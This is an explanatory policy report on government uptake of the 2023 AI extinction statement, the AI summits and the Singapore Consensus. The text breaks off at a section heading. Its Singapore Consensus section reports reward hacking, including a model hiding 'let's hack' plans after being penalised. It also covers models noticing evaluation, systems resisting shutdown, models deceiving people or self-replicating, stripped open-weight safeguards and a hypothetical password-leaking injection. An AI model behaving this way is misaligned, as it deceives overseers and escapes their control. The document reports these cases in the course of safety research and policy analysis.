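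The White House was more guarded when a reporter asked on 30 May whether President Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war and pandemics. Press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre did not answer directly, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). She said that the administration was focused on mitigating AI's risks and that companies had to make sure their products were safe before release. She then described the statement as a letter from "Elon Musk and CEOs", leaving out the scientists. Musk had signed the pause letter in March but not this statement, so she seems to have confused the two.

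John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, answered a similar question the next day. According to the White House transcript, he said the administration had taken AI's promise and challenges seriously since coming into office, and ended, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously." By "this," he may have meant the warning or AI in general. Both officials mentioned a recent White House meeting with company heads, and neither raised the statement unprompted.

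António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, paraphrased the statement on 12 June and made it stronger. According to the transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity", comparable to the danger of nuclear war. The signatories had said that reducing the risk of extinction deserved similar priority, which is a claim about how much attention the risk should get, not how likely it is. A news report, *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023), attributed the comparison to Guterres himself in its opening line, although he had attributed it to the scientists.

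Guterres said the UN must take the warnings seriously, then immediately added that they must not distract from the harm digital technology was already doing. He had called the briefing to discuss disinformation and hate speech online, and he used the extinction warning partly to introduce that subject. But when a reporter asked for his own assessment, he said the removal of human agency was the central question and warned against creating "a monster that nobody will be able to control".

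Guterres announced plans for a high-level advisory body on AI and said he would favour an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, though only member states could create one. The extinction statement contained neither idea. Another reporter at the briefing mentioned that OpenAI had proposed a UN agency, and Guterres said the company's chief executive had recently joined a meeting of his senior managers. He could have heard both the warning and the proposed remedy without reading the statement. His interest in AI also predated the statement. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) recalls telling the General Assembly six years earlier that AI would have a dramatic impact.

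Von der Leyen quoted the 2023 extinction statement in full on 13 September, in her annual address to the European Parliament. In the published text, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023), she introduces it as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She argued that the window to guide the technology responsibly was narrowing. But she named a different "number one priority", ensuring that AI develops in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way".

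Her proposals were not specific to extinction either, and supporting them did not require believing that AI could cause it. She urged Parliament and member states to quickly adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, two years before the extinction statement. She suggested a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. She also announced that European AI start-ups would get access to the EU's supercomputers to train their models.

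Sunak came closest to treating the statement as a reason for policy. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) first listed the danger of weapons, terrorism and crime. He then said that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and quoted the statement in full. He qualified this by saying that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

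Some experts did take that last view. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had said in response to the statement in May that the story of superintelligent AI was familiar from films but false, according to The Herald. Sunak acknowledged the disagreement and uncertainty, but said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of such risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He announced an AI safety institute and confirmed that the coming summit would seek a first international statement on the nature of AI risks. He also said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

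*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which the governments at Bletchley agreed on 1 November, does not contain the 2023 sentence or mention extinction, pandemics or nuclear war. It refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" and to "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories of the 2023 statement had made mitigating the risk the priority, whereas the declaration calls it "especially urgent" to deepen understanding of the risks and of the actions that could address them.

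Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part along with the EU, and all of them had to accept the declaration's wording. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) presented the declaration as a landmark that recognised a shared consensus on AI's opportunities and risks. The public record does not show whether an earlier draft mentioned extinction, so the word's absence may reflect the limits of that consensus or only British officials' preference for a broader term.

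| Date (2023) | Official text or remark | The extinction sentence | Place on the uptake scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May | Sunak's post on Twitter | Shared in full, without endorsement | Acknowledged |
| 30–31 May | White House briefings | Discussed only in answer to questions | Acknowledged |
| 12 June | Guterres's press briefing | Paraphrased in stronger terms | Cited, though by the UN and not by a government |
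| 13 September | Von der Leyen's speech | Quoted in full | Quoted |
| 26 October | Sunak's speech | Quoted in full, with caveats | Quoted, alongside a new institution that broadly matches the request |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | Absent | Partial commitment to cooperate on frontier risks |

The last two placements depend on how much "a global priority" requires. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in the center's press release at the launch that AI needed "the same level of effort" as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war, which included arms control treaties and international inspections. One testing institute and a declaration without binding duties would be a small beginning by that standard, but if the request only meant getting the subject onto the agenda of heads of government, Britain had met it by November.

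These are only examples, and nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often parliamentary records or policy documents mention the statement. A useful count would search the official records of several parliaments for the sentence. It would also sample other speeches about AI from the same months, to show how many politicians discussed severe risks without quoting the statement and how many ignored those risks. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether two full quotations by leaders are many or few. The examples probably overstate the attention the statement received worldwide, because English-language speeches by prominent politicians are the easiest to find.

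### Whether the statement led to the British summit and institute

Britain is the best test of attribution because it did the most and because many of the relevant dates are public.

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| End of March | White paper proposes leaving AI to existing regulators |
| 24 April | Government announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT |
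| 19–21 May | Sunak raises AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Hiroshima |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces that it will host a global summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Government names Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the taskforce |
| 18 July | Britain convenes the UN Security Council's first debate on AI |
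| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park |

In October, Sunak cited the £100 million for the taskforce as evidence that he was acting on developers' warnings. The government had announced that money five weeks before the statement, so it was not a response to this particular warning.

The meeting on 24 May also weakens the case for the statement's influence. The UK Government's official account, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records a discussion of how to develop AI safely and govern it. According to The Herald, the discussion covered risks ranging "from disinformation and national security to existential threats". The subject had therefore reached the prime minister's office at least six days before the statement came out. The three company heads at the meeting, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, all signed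 the statement, so Sunak could have heard their warning in person before he read it online.

This doesn't quite separate the statement from the lobbying. The Center for AI Safety had to collect and verify hundreds of signatures before 30 May, so the company heads may already have decided to sign when they met Sunak. The meeting and the statement could have come from the same campaign of persuasion. If so, publishing the statement still did little to inform Sunak, but the effort to organise it may have encouraged the executives to speak more openly.

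The summit is a more plausible response, because it was announced eight days after the statement. In his first comments on the warning, Sunak had also said that Britain could play a "leadership role" by working with other countries. But he had already raised AI at the G7, and the White House confirmed on the morning of 30 May that Biden would receive him on 8 June, which gave him an obvious occasion to present a British initiative. Eight days is little time to conceive a global summit and sound out the United States, but it is enough to bring forward an announcement or make safety more prominent in it. The statement therefore most plausibly affected the summit's timing or presentation. A planning paper from before 30 May would suggest that even this effect was smaller, while a minute in which officials gave the statement as their reason would suggest a much larger one.

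Sunak's own explanation is the strongest direct evidence of influence, because he named the developers' warnings as a reason to act. In the same speech, he also argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security and that AI companies should not be left "marking their own homework". He expected leadership in safe AI to attract jobs and investment. He had shown the same economic ambition in June at London Tech Week, an industry event, where he urged British entrepreneurs to aim as high as Californian ones, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. A government with these aims had reasons to host a summit even without the extinction statement.

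The AI Safety Institute is a more complicated case because it grew out of the taskforce. In April the government wanted the taskforce to build British capability in foundation models and encourage their safe adoption across the economy. Over the summer it shifted towards testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and in September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The extinction statement came too late to explain the taskforce's original budget, but it might have contributed to this change of purpose.

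Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". By September Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, was on the taskforce's advisory board, and Krueger, who had suggested the statement's one-sentence format, was helping to plan its research. These appointments gave people who took extreme risks seriously some say in what the institute would test, which probably mattered more than a quotation in a speech. But it is hard to credit the statement with them, because Hogarth's essay came before it, and Bengio and Krueger had strong credentials without it.

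The statement appears to have given British policy political cover rather than created it, since the funding came first. Sunak later relied on the signatories' standing to defend an approach that might otherwise have sounded alarmist, especially to an audience he had just told he was optimistic about technology. The statement may well have made that defence easier. It did not persuade him to regulate AI companies, but he could refuse to do so without rejecting it, because the signatories had not asked for regulation.

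There is a stronger case that the wider warnings of spring 2023 influenced the government. Existential threats entered an official account of the prime minister's business between the white paper at the end of March and the meeting on 24 May. The pause letter appeared in March, and Hinton left Google at the start of May to discuss the dangers more openly. Either could have contributed, as could the rapid progress of the models. The extinction statement came out late that spring and then became the most convenient text to quote.

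### The US research plan that came first

In the United States, the statement could not have caused one apparent shift in the administration's attitude to AI risk. About two months before the statement, a reporter told Jean-Pierre of an expert's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause in AI development. The Independent reported that she and several other people in the briefing room chuckled. A week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* contrasted that laughter with the administration's new *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, which calls for research on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". The newsletter took this as a sign that the administration was now "striking a different tune".

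The White House released the plan on 23 May 2023, a week before the statement, so the plan was not a response to it. The plan updated versions from 2016 and 2019, and the administration had asked for public comments on the update in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the public alarm of 2023. Officials could still have added the sentence on existential risk late in the process.

The newsletter did not say that the statement had caused the plan. But it discussed both under the heading of policymakers paying attention to AI risks and did not give the plan's release date, so a reader could easily infer a connection. The contrast with Jean-Pierre's laughter is also weaker than it looks. She had begun her reply by remarking on the reporter's delivery, so she may have been laughing at the way he asked the question. A press secretary's reaction to a surprising question is also poor evidence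 of what the officials drafting a research plan believed at the time.

### How later summits dropped the language

The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "catastrophic" but not "extinction". The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) uses neither and refers to "severe risks" instead. But the ministers in Seoul went further than the governments at Bletchley in describing how people might lose control of an AI system, through models that deceive or manipulate them, get around safeguards, or replicate without human approval. They also planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier models would become severe without mitigation.

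A safety researcher could reasonably prefer this ministerial statement to one that quoted the extinction statement, because it is easier to test whether a model can copy itself than whether it might end humanity. But it was supported by a smaller group of governments than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative joined it, but China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, did not. The leaders' declaration from the previous day, published by the UK Government, lists safety as one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity.

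The main statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, was a clearer break. It credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with advancing cooperation on safety, but it did not mention extinction or catastrophic harm and included none of the thresholds that ministers had hoped to prepare in time for Paris. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. That month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

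India hosted the next summit in February 2026. It was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The declaration at first had 88 endorsers, including the United States, China, the EU and Britain (Bhavsar 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). The total later rose to 91 countries and international organisations (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*), about three times as many as at Bletchley.

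The New Delhi declaration's seven themes include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills, and secure and trusted systems. None is about extinction or loss of control. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* reproduces the declaration's preamble, in which the participants say AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares its benefits. India's technology minister called the summit a "grand success" and pointed to more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments. At the Bletchley summit, Sunak had wanted agreement on the nature of the risks.

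The names of the summits changed from "safety" in 2023 to "action" in 2025 and "impact" in 2026. One explanation is that many of the governments that joined later have few frontier AI companies to supervise and strong reasons to want access to the technology. Domestic politics also matters, since the Trump administration was openly sceptical of safety as a theme. A third possibility is that governments moved the discussion of severe risks into technical bodies, including the scientific assessment commissioned at Bletchley, and no longer needed it in summit declarations. That explanation fits Seoul fairly well, but it fits Paris and New Delhi less well because their main themes were different, not just more technical.

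Individual legislators have kept citing the sentence for longer, some of them in bills. In December 2025 the campaign group ControlAI announced that more than 100 British parliamentarians supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The text they endorsed states that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads had said that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. The 2023 statement did not call for regulation, but this text uses it to support a request that the British government regulate AI. One of the supporters, the former defence secretary Des Browne, had also signed the 2023 statement.

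## The Singapore Consensus and the governments that used it

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 called for more safety research but did not ask governments to regulate AI or slow its development. Singapore's government, which arranged it, has used it most. Officials from several other countries helped to write it, and ministers at a meeting in Singapore called it important, but there is little evidence that any government has changed its spending because of it.

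### How researchers and officials wrote it

Eight researchers, including Bengio, Russell, and Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, planned the meeting of 26 April 2025. They prepared a draft in advance, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and on existing lists of research priorities, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Britain's AI safety institute and NIST, the US standards agency. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text over several rounds.

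Bengio and his co-authors present the Singapore Consensus as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They describe rounds of comments but no vote, so the list of contributors shows who took part, but not whether they agreed with every line.

Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media and telecoms regulator. Staff of AI safety institutes in Britain, France, Japan and South Korea contributed, as did an official from the EU's AI Office, all in their individual capacities. The contributors also included someone from New York City's technology office, but no US federal official.

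Some contributors had backed much stronger demands. Max Tegmark, another of the coordinators, leads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also took part. They could support a research agenda without giving up those demands, and people who opposed a pause could support it too.

### What they agreed to study

The Singapore Consensus sorts technical problems into three areas. The first, risk assessment, covers measuring how much harm an AI system could do. One problem is how to run good uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a harmful task with and without AI. Some companies have used these studies to test whether language models help people plan biological attacks.

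Another problem is how outsiders can test a model thoroughly without learning a company's secrets. Ideally, the auditor could not read the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), and the company could not find out which tests the auditor ran, so it could not prepare the model for them. The Singapore Consensus described this as technically possible, but nobody had settled how much access each kind of test requires or built efficient systems for providing it.

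The second area is the development of trustworthy systems, and one of its central problems is reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developer wanted. The Singapore Consensus cites a model that wrote "let's hack" and then passed a set of programming tests without solving the underlying problems. When the developer trained the model to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them. Researchers therefore need better ways to specify what they want, and penalizing visible signs of reward hacking may make the problem worse.

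Developers can train open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often remove these safeguards with a few dozen further training steps on harmful data. The Consensus calls for research on safeguards that survive this kind of tampering.

Control, the third area, covers what people can do once a system is running. Turning it off can be hard because the system may be spread across many computers or be in the middle of a task that cannot stop abruptly, such as driving a car. A reliable off-switch then needs a backup system that can take over safely. The switch also has to work on a system that tries to prevent the shutdown.

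The other control problem that gets much attention is scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The weaker overseer might get extra computing power, or it might judge a debate between two strong systems. These methods may fail with systems far more capable than humans. One proposal is to estimate how likely oversight is to succeed across a whole chain of systems, each supervising a slightly more capable one.

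Research funders could fairly easily turn most of these problems into a call for grant applications, but legislators would find them much less useful. A legislator who knows that off-switches need more research would still have to decide who should be required to install one.

### Why rivals might share safety research

The most politically interesting idea in the Singapore Consensus is "areas of mutual interest", which comes from a 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate. These are areas where a company or country gains by sharing its research even with competitors. The Singapore Consensus compares them to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but collaborate on safety information. A crash frightens passengers away from flying in general, so each manufacturer benefits when the other's aircraft are safe.

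Suppose an American company discovers a kind of hidden instruction that makes AI agents reveal their users' passwords. Telling a Chinese competitor would make the competitor's agents safer but hardly more capable. If the company keeps quiet and those agents leak millions of passwords, customers may lose trust in both companies' products. The American company therefore gives up little by sharing the discovery and protects itself as well as its competitor.

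The argument depends on the research being more useful for safety than for competition. The Singapore Consensus suggests risk thresholds, methods for verifying that others keep their commitments, and records of serious incidents. It also recognises an exception, where a country wants to warn others that a new model could help criminals but the technique it used to draw out the model's most dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share.

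In practice the line will often be hard to draw. Businesses hesitate to use AI agents they consider unreliable, so a company that learns how to make its agents reliable has a commercial advantage and a reason to keep the method secret. The aviation comparison also overlooks that aircraft makers share safety information within a system of regulators and accident investigators, whereas the Consensus tries to identify what rivals would share out of self-interest. Self-interest may be enough for a company to warn its rivals about a specific flaw, but it seems less likely to produce a full account of an embarrassing accident.

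### What the text leaves out

The Consensus gives no probability of a catastrophe. It repeats the International AI Safety Report's finding that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is in the next several years, then quotes the 2023 extinction statement in full as one view among several. It concludes that the disagreement is a reason for better research on the risk, a conclusion that people on both sides can accept.

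The Singapore Consensus also excludes research on AI policy, though it says that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. It proposes no law, licensing scheme or limit on how powerful models may become. It does suggest studying how to build systems with little autonomy or with knowledge of only one field, and how to define technical "red lines" for dangerous abilities, but it leaves others to decide whether governments should enforce those lines.

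### The second edition

At a research dinner in January 2026, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said that the government was "assessing the need for a second edition" (Teo, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, 2026). By the India summit in February, the government had decided to go ahead, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* attributes the update to more capable models, the expected spread of AI agents and a growing number of incidents, including scams and cyberattacks.

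Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published the new version in July.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Planning or steering committee | 8 researchers | 14 people, including an IMDA official and the head of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum |
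| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Added material | – | Companion report on managing the risks of AI agents; research priorities sorted by policy area |

Societal resilience means preparing society for failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. It was a short part of the control section in 2025, and its promotion reflects a less optimistic view of prevention. The drafters also changed their account of loss of control. In 2025 they wrote that AI systems were increasingly able to undermine human control, but not yet enough to cause a loss of control. In 2026 they described such abilities and behaviours as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. In one of their examples, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that a Claude model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests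 could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned.

The companion report is closer to practical guidance than to a research agenda. It sets out ten principles for AI agents, including that an agent should have only the access it needs for its task (least privilege) and that people must be able to interrupt it. For each principle, the report describes governance measures from places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

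The drafters still insist that the Consensus is "not a policy document", but they came much closer to policy this time. They translated their priorities into seven areas that a ministry would recognise, such as child safety, cyber misuse and open-weight models. They also urged the leaders of the main AI powers to agree on sharing information and collaborating on research. They wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better methods will not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms", but they did not say what those mechanisms should be. The point about existing methods is awkward for a text about research priorities, because it implies that a shortage of research is often not the main problem.

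### How Singapore has used its own text

Singapore's government planned an official audience for the Consensus before the researchers had agreed on it. Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, told the participants on 26 April that she hoped their work would feed into policy discussions, including a roundtable of digital ministers a month later. She complained that important research often fails to reach policymakers because they and researchers are poorly connected. That is a sensible reason to bring the two groups together, but it means the ministers' attention was part of the host's plan and not an independent reaction.

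Teo has since cited the Consensus at several international meetings. She presented it to other governments at the UN's dialogue on AI governance as part of Singapore's response to how little anyone knows about AI risks (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). She mentioned it again at a panel on science organised by the UN's digital technology office (*Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*).

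Praise for the Consensus can look more independent than it is. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls the Consensus a powerful tool for governments. IMDA employees wrote the article, and a disclaimer says that the views are theirs and not necessarily the OECD's. Someone counting references to the Consensus on the websites of international organisations could easily record the host's recommendation of its own document as uptake by the OECD.

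Singapore has an interest in being known for this work. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said that Singapore could not outspend the largest investors in AI and would compete by offering a trusted environment. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". This gives Singapore a reason to cite the Consensus even if the text has no effect on its policy, though the government's interest in safety may still be sincere.

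Spending is a better test of the Consensus's influence, and it shows little sign of any. In January 2026 the government announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research over the five years to 2030. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) names "responsible AI" as one of four priorities for fundamental research, alongside others such as resource-efficient AI. The announcement does not mention the Consensus. Teo mentioned it in her speech that evening while describing a meeting with Bengio in Davos, before she turned to the plan. She explained the interest in resource-efficient research at length, citing Singapore's limited energy and its climate targets, but mentioned responsible AI only briefly.

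A smaller grant programme matches the Consensus much better but cannot be a result of it, because AI Singapore, a national research programme, announced it on 15 April 2025, 11 days before the researchers met. The *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* offered up to S$1.2 million per project for research on four themes. One was the control of AI agents, including their alignment, safety and evaluation. The subject was clearly already on Singapore's agenda. Singapore also already had an AI safety institute, and a member of it contributed to the first edition of the Consensus.

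Singapore's new scheme for accrediting independent AI testers is a more plausible case. Teo announced it on 18 May 2026, the opening day of the second meeting, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. The 2025 text had called for work to enable outside audits, and accreditation helps businesses find auditors they can trust. But in early 2025, before the first meeting, Singapore had already launched a pilot to match AI companies with outside testers, and Teo presented accreditation as a continuation of the country's earlier testing work. The Consensus may have strengthened the case for the scheme, but it probably did not supply the idea.

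Teo's speech on the same day contains the only explicit link between the text and money. She said the government was encouraged by "offers of funding" for global research projects that the Consensus had prioritised. She didn't name the funders or the amounts, and the offers may have come from foundations or companies. Any later research grants that cite the Consensus as the reason for choosing a project would be much better evidence of influence than all the speeches together.

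On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went well beyond research when he told the UN General Assembly that countries should negotiate a framework convention on AI safety, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details for later. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, notes that the proposal came amid loud calls for safety from technology leaders, researchers and lawmakers. Balakrishnan wanted common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). The Consensus had left such matters out, so the proposal does not carry out any request in it.

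The match is closer on incident reporting. The Singapore Consensus suggested in 2025 that companies or countries share records of serious AI incidents so that everyone could learn from them. On 28 October 2026, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot to do roughly that. He argued that the lessons of serious incidents should not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). A month earlier another minister, Tan Kiat How, had similarly argued at a forum on China that countries with different regulations could still find common ground on evaluating models and reporting incidents (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026).

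This reasoning is very similar to the idea of mutual interest, which officials who had worked on the Consensus for more than a year would have known well. But the containment failures of 2026 had made incident reporting an obvious subject for any government to raise. It seems most likely that the incidents prompted Singapore to raise the subject, and that the Consensus gave it a ready argument for why rivals should join.

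### What other governments did

The clearest response from outside Singapore came at the ministers' roundtable on 28 May 2025, 20 days after publication. Teo (2025) reported in *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* that ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations attended. After experts presented the three research areas, the participants acknowledged the Consensus as "an important document to drive future global conversations" among governments, companies and researchers. They also stressed the need for government-funded joint research between industry and universities.

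On the uptake scale, this is an acknowledgement by a group of governments, but it is weak evidence of any one government's position. The host chaired the closed-door meeting and wrote the summary. The summary does not name the countries, so nobody can check whether a particular government repeated the view at home. It also contains no pledge of money, and its sentence about funding reads as agreement on a principle.

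The lists of contributors are the most direct evidence for the United States, China, the EU, Britain and India. The 2026 list includes staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office, India's ministry of electronics and information technology, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. It again includes no US federal official. These people contributed as individuals. Their participation shows that their employers knew of the work and let them take part, but it is not an official citation or evidence about their governments' budgets.

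We would need to search the AI strategies, research programmes and legislative records of the five to learn whether any of them has cited the Consensus. Until then, their place on the scale is unknown, which is different from "no recorded response". It is easier to establish that US federal officials are absent from both lists, but their absence could have several explanations, including travel restrictions and a lack of interest in international safety meetings.

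The AI safety institutes have worked together on problems that the Consensus covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Singapore AISI's web page for the second edition, lists joint tests with the institute's South Korean counterpart. The two institutes gave AI agents 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks and checked whether the agents leaked sensitive data. Some agents completed a task but still mishandled the data, so checking only the finished work would have missed the problem. The tests are a good example of the shared evaluation research that the drafters wanted, but the page does not present them as a result of the Consensus. The international network of institutes had also begun joint testing in November 2024, before the Consensus existed.

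Britain leads the largest related funding programme. Granted AI, a website about research grants, reports that the programme has grown from £15 million to £27 million, with support from the Canadian and Australian institutes, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. It funds alignment research, much of which would fit under the Consensus's headings. That overlap is weak evidence that the Consensus influenced the programme, because Britain's institute had its own list of research priorities before the Singapore meeting, and the Consensus drew on that list. The British priorities may well have shaped the Consensus instead.

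People outside government have cited the text as a diplomatic model. At a session on coordinating AI safety, Eileen Donahoe, a former US diplomat, named it, along with the International AI Safety Report, as a meaningful contribution from countries that do not build frontier AI, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. At a ministers' panel in February 2026, the moderator, Lee Tiedrich, who was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, brought it up in a question to Teo, according to *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026). These references show that the text has a reputation among specialists, but none of them is an instance of a government using it.

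### Whether research is the only thing rivals can agree on

Supporters of the Consensus can argue that research is the one subject on which rival states will allow agreement. Two months before the researchers met, the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. Yet people from American and Chinese companies, universities and laboratories then agreed on a detailed technical agenda, and did so again a year later with more Chinese institutions on the steering committee. On this view, the Consensus had to leave out regulation and forecasts of catastrophe for both sides to take part, and their participation justified the omissions.

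Rival governments can agree on political texts if the wording is general enough. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and endorsed the New Delhi declaration in 2026, so the strong version of this argument is wrong. Calling the Consensus an agreement between rivals is also misleading, because a small third country hosted it, researchers wrote it as individuals, and no US federal official took part. Although agreeing on what to study was never the hardest part, it is useful to know that scientists from competing countries can do so.

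A more sceptical explanation is that the Consensus was easy to welcome because it required so little. The ministers in Singapore could call it important without changing a law, paying for a project or telling a company to do anything. Some parts of the text, such as sharing incident records or building hardware that lets states verify each other's commitments, would require more of governments, but acknowledging the document did not commit anyone to them.

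Both explanations could be true, because a text narrow enough for rivals to discuss will usually be easy to endorse. But if rivals can cooperate on shared research, American and Chinese institutions should eventually fund projects together or exchange data on incidents. So far, the cross-border work that followed has been between governments already on good terms, such as Singapore and South Korea, or Britain, Canada and Australia. That favours the sceptics for now, although joint research takes time to arrange and the second edition came out only in July 2026. Wong's incident-reporting pilot would be a fairer test than another declaration, because a government that joined it would have to hand over information it might prefer to keep.

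## Calls for a pause, red lines and a ban, and the governments that declined

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers signed four groups of texts that asked governments for a six-month pause in AI development, limits that no AI system may cross, an international agreement on such limits by the end of 2026, and a ban on superintelligence. No government has granted any of these requests in full. Officials took up parts of them, usually the parts that let development continue, and a few explained why they would go no further.

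### The pause letter and the 12 legislators who answered it

The March 2023 letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium only if the labs did not act quickly. More than 1,000 technology figures had signed by the time the first official reply appeared, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

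No government imposed a pause. Twelve members of the European Parliament replied in April with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They came from five political groups, ranging from the Greens to the conservatives. All of them were working on the AI Act, including both co-rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through Parliament. They signed for themselves and not for Parliament, but few people had more say over what the law would contain.

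The legislators shared "some of the concerns" in the pause letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They endorsed what they called its core message, the need for "significant political attention", although the letter's main request was to stop training large models. They described the moratorium in one sentence and never said whether they would support it. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the co-rapporteurs, called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News, but he also treated the letter as a useful signal.

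Instead of a pause, the 12 promised to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act, which until then had mainly covered specific high-risk uses of AI. They asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a global summit to agree on principles for developing and controlling very powerful AI. They also wanted companies to be more open with regulators and asked other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to show restraint.

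Much of this happened. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has separate obligations for general-purpose models, and governments did hold a summit, though Britain convened it. It is less clear how much the pause letter contributed to either. The legislators wrote that the arrival of powerful AI, its spread among the public and its rapid improvement had made them "pause and reflect" on their work, and they mentioned the letter only after that. The letter may have made stricter rules easier to defend, but EU member states had put provisions on general-purpose AI into their negotiating position in December 2022, before the letter existed.

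In the reply, senior European legislators publicly asked for a global AI summit six weeks before the extinction statement came out, so that statement cannot have been the source of the idea for the Bletchley summit.

### The limits that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on

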